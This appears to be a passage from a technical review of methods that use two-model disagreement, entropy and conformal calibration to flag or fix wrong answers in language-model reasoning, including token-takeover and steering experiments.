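Averaged over 15 model pairs, the area under the curve on MMLU was 60.4 for CMP and 53.1 for the answering model's entropy. On GSM8K, the areas were 42.5 and 40.3. The area is roughly the average accuracy, in percent, over all the shares of answers a user might keep. Discarding answers at random would leave accuracy at the models' ordinary level, which averages about 43% on MMLU and 36% on GSM8K for these pairs. CMP therefore improves on random discarding by about 17 points on MMLU and 7 on GSM8K, and entropy improves on it by about 10 and 5.

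These averages can hide high accuracy among the answers with the lowest CMP. With Qwen-7B as the reference model, the 20% of Qwen-0.5B's MMLU answers with the lowest CMP were nearly all correct, although the model's overall accuracy was 42%. A user could accept those answers and send the rest elsewhere.

Gorbett and Jana say that CMP can improve accuracy in this way without labelled data or threshold calibration, which is true if the user discards the worst-scoring half of the answers. But without labels, the user cannot know how many of the remaining answers are wrong, or which threshold would keep the error rate below 5%.

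### Turning a spike count into a probability

Li and colleagues convert the number of spikes in a solution into a probability that the answer is right. A solution with no spikes gets 0.95, each spike lowers this by 0.09, and solutions with ten or more get 0.05. The researchers chose these numbers by hand and used them for every model and benchmark in their main experiments.

The result's expected calibration error averaged 13.0 percentage points, compared with 32.7 to 42.4 for three standard scores based on the answering model's own distribution. Expected calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged over bands of solutions with similar stated confidence.

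However, they measured this on samples with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. In use, Qwen2.5-7B solves 9% of AIME 2025 problems and 76% of MATH-500 problems. If a spike count is equally common in right and wrong solutions, a confidence of 0.5 is correct for the balanced sample, but among all the model's solutions with that count, 9% would be right on AIME 2025 and 76% on MATH-500. Fitting the probability to labelled solutions from the intended task would avoid this problem.

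A threshold is much easier to interpret when the probability it applies to is calibrated. In *Vanguard* (2026), a judging model decides whether to accept steps drafted for an AI agent. The paper points out that with a calibrated judge, a threshold of 0.98 means tolerating an error rate of up to 2% per accepted step. At the full 2%, a solution with 20 accepted steps would contain at least one error about a third of the time if the errors were independent.

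### Guarantees on the error rate

The simplest way to choose a threshold for a target error rate is to take the loosest one that meets the target on labelled data, as *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) does. However, the observed error rate in a small sample can be well below the true rate by chance. If one of 20 accepted answers is wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 22%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the loosest one that passes makes such an underestimate more likely.

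Two statistical methods allow for this. Learn-then-Test keeps the error rate below a target with a stated confidence, while conformal risk control limits the expected error rate (*When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, 2026).

In its usual form, Learn-then-Test starts with the strictest threshold and tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target. It moves to a looser threshold each time the labelled data reject this hypothesis, and stops the first time they don't. Even if none of the accepted solutions is wrong, meeting a 5% target with 95% confidence takes at least 59 of them, and a 1% target takes 299.

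In *ThinkJev* (2026), Learn-then-Test with a 5% error target let the system's fast component answer 24.5% of Qwen3.5-27B's test decisions, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. With a 1% target, it let the fast component answer none of them. For another model, the error rate was 10.5% against a 10% target. The method allows the error rate to exceed the target with low probability.

Conformal risk control uses a simpler rule. If $k$ of $n$ labelled solutions are both accepted and wrong at some threshold, it chooses the loosest threshold for which

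$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the target. With 199 solutions and a 5% target, $k$ can be at most 9. The extra 1 allows for the next solution being wrong.

This version limits the chance that the system accepts a wrong solution, measured across all solutions, including those it rejects. A system that accepts only 10% of solutions could meet a 5% limit even if half of the accepted ones were wrong. The error rate among accepted solutions matters more to someone relying on an accepted answer, so *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) aims to control that rate instead. The chance of accepting a wrong solution is easier to use for chains of models, because the risks at each stage add up to the total. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) uses this property to divide a single error limit among several models.

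Both methods assume that new problems are drawn at random from the same source as the labelled ones, so a threshold certified on GSM8K has no guarantee on AIME. Even if the calibration set mixes several groups of problems, a single threshold can fail for some of them. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) set a single threshold so that sets of possible answers would contain the right one 90% of the time. On one dataset, this threshold missed the target in 16 of 51 languages, while a separate threshold for each language met it on average in all 51. The threshold for a two-model score would also need recalibrating if either model were replaced or retrained.

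*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) is one of several studies that apply these methods to reasoning. It uses two thresholds on a model's own confidence to decide when the model should stop. The upper threshold stops the reasoning when confidence is high, which risks accepting a wrong answer. The lower one stops it when confidence is rising too slowly, which risks abandoning a problem that the model would have solved. The method uses labelled problems to set both thresholds so that the risk stays within a limit the user chooses. A disagreement alarm that cut off bad attempts would work like the lower threshold, so its calibration would need to count the attempts it cut off that would have succeeded.

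*Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) applies Learn-then-Test to the complete procedure it will use rather than to raw scores. The takeover recipe would benefit from the same approach. Its calibration runs should include takeovers, because they change the later text.

None of these studies calibrated token-level disagreement between two language models. The closest is *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026), which combined scores from GPT-4o and Claude with other signals to judge database queries. It could certify only its loosest target, an error rate of 40%. At that setting, it accepted 16% of the questions, and 22% of those answers were wrong.

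*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a calibration rule that works with any uncertainty score, including disagreement. But disagreement may not separate right solutions from wrong ones well enough to certify a low error rate. If Qwen3-0.6B-Base solved 30% of the 500 calibration problems, it would produce 150 right solutions and 350 wrong ones. To certify a 5% error rate with no errors among the accepted solutions, at least 59 of the 150 right solutions would need lower disagreement than all 350 wrong ones. That seems unlikely with an AUROC of 0.851.

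### Alarms while the model is still writing

A monitor that checks an unfinished solution many times has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 100 checks would produce at least one in 99% of correct solutions. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in a different setting, where tests were used to detect changes in how an automated judge scores text. A standard test, repeated at every observation, raised false alarms on 67% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 75% in another. A sequential test, which allows for repeated checking, raised them on 3%.

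One solution is to treat each finished text as a single observation. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of models that control robots, records the highest score each successful run reaches and sets the threshold from those maxima. With 99 correct solutions and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th-smallest maximum. A new correct solution from the same source would then have at most a 5% chance of ever crossing it.

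For disagreement, the early peak would probably determine this threshold and make the monitor less sensitive later on. The robot study also tests thresholds that change over time, based on the average course of successful runs. A similar threshold for disagreement could allow high scores in the opening lines and still flag smaller rises later.

*E-valuator* (2025) instead accumulates evidence from a verifier, a model that scores each step of a partial solution. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula:

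$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{wrong}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{right}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}.$$

The ratio is the probability of the scores so far in a wrong solution divided by their probability in a right one. The alarm sounds when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% limit. If the two probabilities are known exactly, the ratio for a right solution has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the monitor checks. Suppose spikes occur independently in 10% of the steps of wrong solutions and 5% of the steps of right ones. Each spike doubles the ratio and each step without one lowers it by about 5%, so five spikes in a row from the start would trigger the alarm.

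In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated from labelled solutions, so the guarantee is no longer exact. *E-valuator* also has a version that sets the alarm level from calibration data. This version's guarantee holds only with high probability, but it can detect more failures.

The limit applies only to false alarms among correct solutions, so the share of flagged solutions that are wrong still depends on how many of all the solutions are wrong.

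*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses a sequential test that needs no labelled solutions. Without labels, its guarantee can only cover how the signal behaves, and a model can still settle confidently on a wrong answer. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) is closer to a two-model score because it compares each step with a fixed baseline, called a skeleton. It tests whether the text has accumulated enough information, not whether the answer is right.

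A sequential test of disagreement would be fairly easy to try on Shen and colleagues' existing data. GSM8K comes with an answer key, so their 500 calibration solutions need no further labelling. About 150 correct solutions would be enough to set a 5% false-alarm limit from the maxima, but the limit would hold only for text without takeovers on problems like those in GSM8K.

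## What happens when the flagged tokens are replaced

Replacement experiments test whether the flagged tokens help cause wrong answers. Without them, disagreement might be high in failed solutions only because the problems are hard or the solutions are long. The reference model writes the token at a flagged position, the answering model continues from there, and the researchers check whether more solutions end in the right answer. The problem and the answering model stay the same, so any improvement must come from the replaced tokens.

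Tokens from a stronger model might help wherever they appear. If the reference model wrote every token, the combined system would be the reference model. An experiment therefore has to compare different ways of choosing which tokens to replace, preferably with the same number of replacements.

### Taking over one token at a time

Shen and colleagues ran both models at every step. When the cross-entropy passed the calibrated threshold, Qwen3-8B wrote one token, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base resumed at the next position. They used 400 problems from the six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows averages that weight each benchmark equally.

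| Tokens written by Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| 4%, at disagreement spikes | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| 13%, at disagreement spikes | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| 10%, at random positions | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| 25%, at random positions | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| 25%, all at the opening | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| All | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Replacing 4% of tokens at spikes worked slightly better than replacing 25% at random. Most random replacements probably changed nothing, because the two models usually favour the same token. But a random quarter of all positions should include about a quarter of the spikes. In the setting where 13% of tokens were spikes, that would be about 3% of all tokens, which may be why random replacement did nearly as well.

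The result for the opening is harder to reconcile with the paper's view that a few early planning choices decide the outcome. In that test, Qwen3-8B wrote an opening a quarter as long as its own full solution, and the small model then finished alone. This removed any early mistakes the small model would have made, yet accuracy was only half of what takeover at 13% achieved, so later positions must matter too. The test also replaced the spikes along with everything around them, so it can't establish Shen and colleagues' conclusion that only the spikes within the opening are decisive.

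The paper reports that takeover at 13% recovers 157% of the Pass@8 gap between the base model and Qwen3-0.6B, a model of the same size trained to reason. Qwen3-0.6B has a Pass@8 of 64.1% and an accuracy of 43.4%. Takeover closes 61% of the accuracy gap between the base model and Qwen3-8B, which supplied the tokens.

Takeover at 13% rarely stopped the small model from solving problems it had solved alone. Without takeover, the small model solved 188 of the 400 problems at least once in eight attempts. With takeover, it solved 152 of the other 212 and lost 3 of the 188. This count can miss harm, since a problem that drops from seven correct attempts to one still counts as solved. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the answering model, takeover at 6% lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 75.4% to 72.0% but raised Pass@8 from 93% to 97%.

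The effect also appeared in a pair of same-size Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.6% accuracy alone. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the reference model, accuracy rose to 12.0% with takeover at 3%, 38.0% at 12% and 55.4% at 20%. The reference model alone reached 64.8%. This pair needed more takeovers than the Qwen3 pair, as one might expect if training a model to imitate another's solutions changes its predictions at many positions.

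A test on 50 science questions from GPQA Diamond is less convincing. Takeover at 5% raised accuracy from 22.5% to 37.1%, but takeover at 1% lowered it to 18.8%, and with so few questions each figure is uncertain by several points. Shen and colleagues also note that Pass@8 rose from 78% to 88%, above Qwen3-8B's 78%, but each question has four options, so eight random guesses would include the right one 90% of the time.

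### Entropy works better as a trigger

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other scores, the KL divergence and the answering model's own entropy, calibrating each the same way.

| Trigger | Tokens written by Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| KL divergence | 8% | 55.4% | 74.6% |
| KL divergence | 17% | 65.4% | 79.8% |
| Entropy | 8% | 65.8% | 87.2% |
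| Entropy | 20% | 71.3% | 86.4% |

The entropy trigger, which doesn't use the reference model to choose positions, was 13 points more accurate than the cross-entropy trigger, with fewer takeovers. Its Pass@8 nearly equalled that of Qwen3-8B working alone. Of the paper's results, this is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that disagreement locates the decisive tokens. A 13-point difference over 400 problems is unlikely to be due to chance.

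Shen and colleagues present entropy as a substitute for disagreement that needs less compute, because the two scores largely pick out the same tokens. But entropy did much better than disagreement, while a mere substitute should do slightly worse. The cross-entropy trigger used more takeovers than the KL trigger at 8% and was slightly less accurate, but its Pass@8 was higher.

Part of the reason may be the rule that a score must stand out from the average of the previous 64 tokens. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few extreme scores can raise that average and block takeovers in the next few lines. Entropy usually has less extreme peaks, so it would block fewer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the KL divergence also has extreme values. Ranking positions by each score and replacing the same share of them, without the local average, would give a cleaner comparison.

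Another possibility is that better tokens help most where the answering model is unsure. If it divides its probability among several continuations, sampling will often pick a poor one. If it is confident and the reference model disagrees, the replacement is a token the answering model would almost never write, and the answering model may be less able to continue from there.

Other research also suggests that uncertain tokens are influential. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that the highest-entropy tokens typically connect one part of the reasoning to the next, while the lowest-entropy tokens complete words or expressions. The paper calls the high-entropy tokens forks because different choices there lead to different lines of reasoning. *Less is More* (2025) improved reasoning by intervening only at high-entropy tokens, without a second model. It used classifier-free guidance, which adjusts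 a model's predictions by comparing them with the same model's predictions in a different context.

In the entropy experiment, the reference model supplied better tokens but did not help choose the positions to replace. A second model is expected to help by flagging confident errors, which entropy misses. For this pair, though, correcting uncertain choices seems to have helped more than correcting confident ones. KL divergence may still add something to entropy. An experiment could test this by flagging positions where either score is high and comparing the result with entropy alone, at the same number of takeovers.

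The entropy trigger is also more practical because it needs predictions from the larger model, Qwen3-8B, at only about 8% of steps. The cross-entropy and KL triggers need them at every step, and a model run that often could write the whole solution itself, with 78.1% accuracy. Shen and colleagues therefore describe the disagreement trigger as a diagnostic tool.

### Swapping tokens in both directions

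Inserting good tokens into a solution can show that they are enough to improve it, while removing them from good solutions tests whether the stronger model depends on them. The Qwen Pilot Team did both in *Sparse but Critical*, using Qwen2.5-32B and versions of it trained by reinforcement learning with SimpleRL and DAPO.

The researchers replaced tokens wherever the Jensen–Shannon divergence passed a threshold between 0.03 and 0.10. To see how accuracy changed with the number of replacements, they also stopped after different numbers of replacements and let the original model finish alone. Each figure comes from 32 attempts at each of 30 problems. The replacement counts exclude cases where both models produced the same token.

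| Benchmark | Text written mainly by | Tokens swapped in from | Changed tokens per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Original model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Original model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Original model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Original model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
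| AIME 2025 | Original model | SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Original model | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025 | Original model | DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Original model | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% | below 4.5% |

Replacing 10% of the tokens or fewer was enough to produce or remove roughly the whole benefit of training. On AIME 2025, the original model with 13 SimpleRL tokens per solution scored just over a point higher than SimpleRL alone, though the difference could be chance.

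Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, which fits the idea that many small choices each affect the chance of success. If each solution depended on a single fatal token, most of the change should come from swapping that token. But the curve could still be gradual if that token came at different places in different solutions.

The original model's replacement tokens were mostly plausible continuations, even though they ruined the trained model's solutions. Replacing a token can therefore have a large effect even when neither the token nor its replacement is an error.

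For DAPO on AIME 2024, replacing randomly chosen tokens in the original model's text improved accuracy much more slowly than replacing tokens at high-divergence positions. A similar control for the opposite direction would replace the trained model's tokens at the same positions with other tokens to which the trained model assigns high probability. This would show whether accuracy drops because of the original model's tokens or because of any change at a sensitive position.

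### A router that sees only the small model

Fu and colleagues use a small network, which they call a router, to determine when to use the large model. The router has 56 million parameters, and its only inputs are the small model's 100 highest token scores, internal state and proposed next token. When the router predicts that the proposed token would change the meaning, the large model generates the token at that position instead.

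The table compares the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek models with the combination. All three used greedy decoding with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Small model | Small model with router | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 12% | 55% | 57% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9% | 39% | 45% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8% | 44% | 46% |

The large model wrote 11–15% of the tokens. As with the entropy trigger, the small model's own outputs were enough to find useful positions to replace during generation. But the router's training did require the large model, because its labels were based on both models' predictions.

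Those labels seem to matter. When Fu and colleagues trained the router to flag every token on which the models differed, AIME accuracy was 40%, and the large model wrote 14.4% of the tokens. When they trained it to flag only differences that changed the meaning, accuracy was 55%, or nine more problems out of 60, and the large model wrote 12.4% of the tokens. Disagreement alone was therefore a worse guide to which tokens to replace. The comparison doesn't include a plain entropy threshold, so it doesn't show how much the trained router improves on entropy alone.

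Using both models' predictions to choose positions can still reduce the number of tokens the large model has to write. When Fu and colleagues chose positions with the labelling procedure itself, the two models together solved nearly all the AIME problems that the large model could solve alone, with the large model writing only 3% of the tokens. The procedure is too slow for practical use and the test covered only 17 problems, but the result suggests that the router calls the large model at many positions where it isn't needed.

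Some of the improvement probably comes from more solutions reaching an answer. The small model's AIME solutions averaged 28,200 tokens, close to the limit, compared with 15,200 for the large model and 18,400 for the combination. The small model also scored 8% on GPQA, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its solutions there probably ended without an answer. A few tokens from the large model could break a repetition loop or bring a solution to an end without correcting any particular step.

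### Better steps or a different style

Replacing the flagged tokens shows that those positions influence the outcome, but not that the original tokens were wrong. For example, if the reference model replaces the small model's opening "To" with "Okay", "To" wasn't a mistake, but "Okay" may lead the small model to write a longer solution and check its work.

The soccer example from Shen and colleagues fits this explanation. With takeovers, the solution begins with the marker that opens a reasoning model's thinking, reaches the right total of 16 goals, and then checks that total several times.

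The swap counts in *Sparse but Critical* also suggest that the swaps changed the length of solutions. Dividing the number of changed tokens by the percentage of tokens changed gives a rough length. On AIME 2024, this is about 3,600 tokens for the original model's solutions with DAPO tokens and 1,700 for DAPO's solutions with the original model's tokens, so the swaps changed more than isolated steps.

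Changing the style alone can produce a large gain. In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a small model trained to follow instructions inserted words into a much larger base model's text whenever the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the model family. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-27b solved 6.7% of problems alone and the 2-billion-parameter helper solved 63.8%, but together they solved 74.6%. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, the two models scored 6.7% and 4.7% alone and 86.0% together.

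The helper could hardly do the letter task itself, so it can't have supplied most of the ability. Fei and colleagues found that most of the inserted words were formatting or transitions, such as "So, let's". These led the base model to write out its steps instead of answering immediately. A larger helper brought little further benefit.

Base models also score poorly in some set-ups for reasons unrelated to their reasoning ability. Shen and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, marked as wrong any that their software couldn't read, and found that the model solved 16.9% of GSM8K problems. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports 45.6% for the same model, with greedy decoding, a different prompt and a language model as the grader. Some of the gain from takeover may therefore be ability that the base model would have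 shown in a better set-up.

Venhoff and colleagues came closest to separating the choice of style from the choice of token. They sorted the sentences that each reasoning model wrote into 5 to 15 kinds of behaviour. For each kind, they trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the base model's internal activations to make that behaviour more likely. Wherever the base and reasoning models predicted different tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to apply, but the base model still chose the token.

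Steering recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap on average in four pairs where reinforcement learning had produced the reasoning model, and it affected only about 5–12% of tokens. It recovered about 11% in the other five pairs, whose reasoning models had learned at least partly by imitating solutions. A few vectors can't contain the answers to particular problems, so the 76% recovery suggests that a base model often needs only a signal about what kind of step to take next.

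Both the choice of positions and the choice of behaviours affected accuracy. In the two reinforcement-learning pairs that Venhoff and colleagues tested further, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Applying a randomly chosen behaviour lowered this to 20–28%. Steering at random positions recovered 28% for the larger pair and −8% for the smaller, where accuracy fell.

Their study also includes the Llama pair that Shen and colleagues used, but the result for that pair was very different. Steering recovered essentially none of the gap, whereas takeover at 12% closed about 55% of it. The inserted tokens may therefore have supplied something that the steering vectors could not. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find good vectors for such pairs.

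The router results are stronger evidence that style is not the full explanation. Both DeepSeek models had already learned to write long solutions and check their own work, so the large model's tokens did not need to introduce that style. Those tokens still raised AIME accuracy from 12% to 55%, although some of the increase may come from ending loops.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

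A direct test would start from flagged positions in failed solutions by Qwen3-0.6B-Base. At each position, researchers would make one of four changes and let the small model finish alone many times:

1. Keep the original token.
2. Let the small model draw a different token.
3. Insert the reference model's token.
4. Insert a stock phrase such as "Wait, let me check", whatever the problem.

If the reference model's token corrects a mistake, it should help more than the stock phrase. If it mainly changes the style, the two should help about equally, and both should make the solutions longer. The small model's second draw would show how much of the benefit comes from sampling again. Zhu and colleagues rescued more than a fifth of failed solutions just by generating new continuations from before the error.

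Replacing one token may have only a small effect. If 16 takeovers in a 400-token solution raise accuracy by 16 points, each adds about one point on average. Detecting a one-point difference would take roughly 10,000 continuations for each version, or about 300 positions with 32 continuations each. Researchers could also use the stock phrase at every flagged position in a solution and compare the total gain with the gain from ordinary takeover.

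Repeating the test with Qwen3-0.6B instead of its base version would keep the style more consistent, because Qwen3-0.6B has already learned to reason at length. If takeovers from Qwen3-8B still raised its accuracy well above 43.4%, a change in style could not explain the gain.

To link the result to mistakes, someone who doesn't know which replacements helped would also have to label the original tokens as right or wrong. If the reference model's tokens helped just as much when they replaced right tokens as when they replaced wrong ones, disagreement would identify tokens that influence the outcome, whether or not they are errors.
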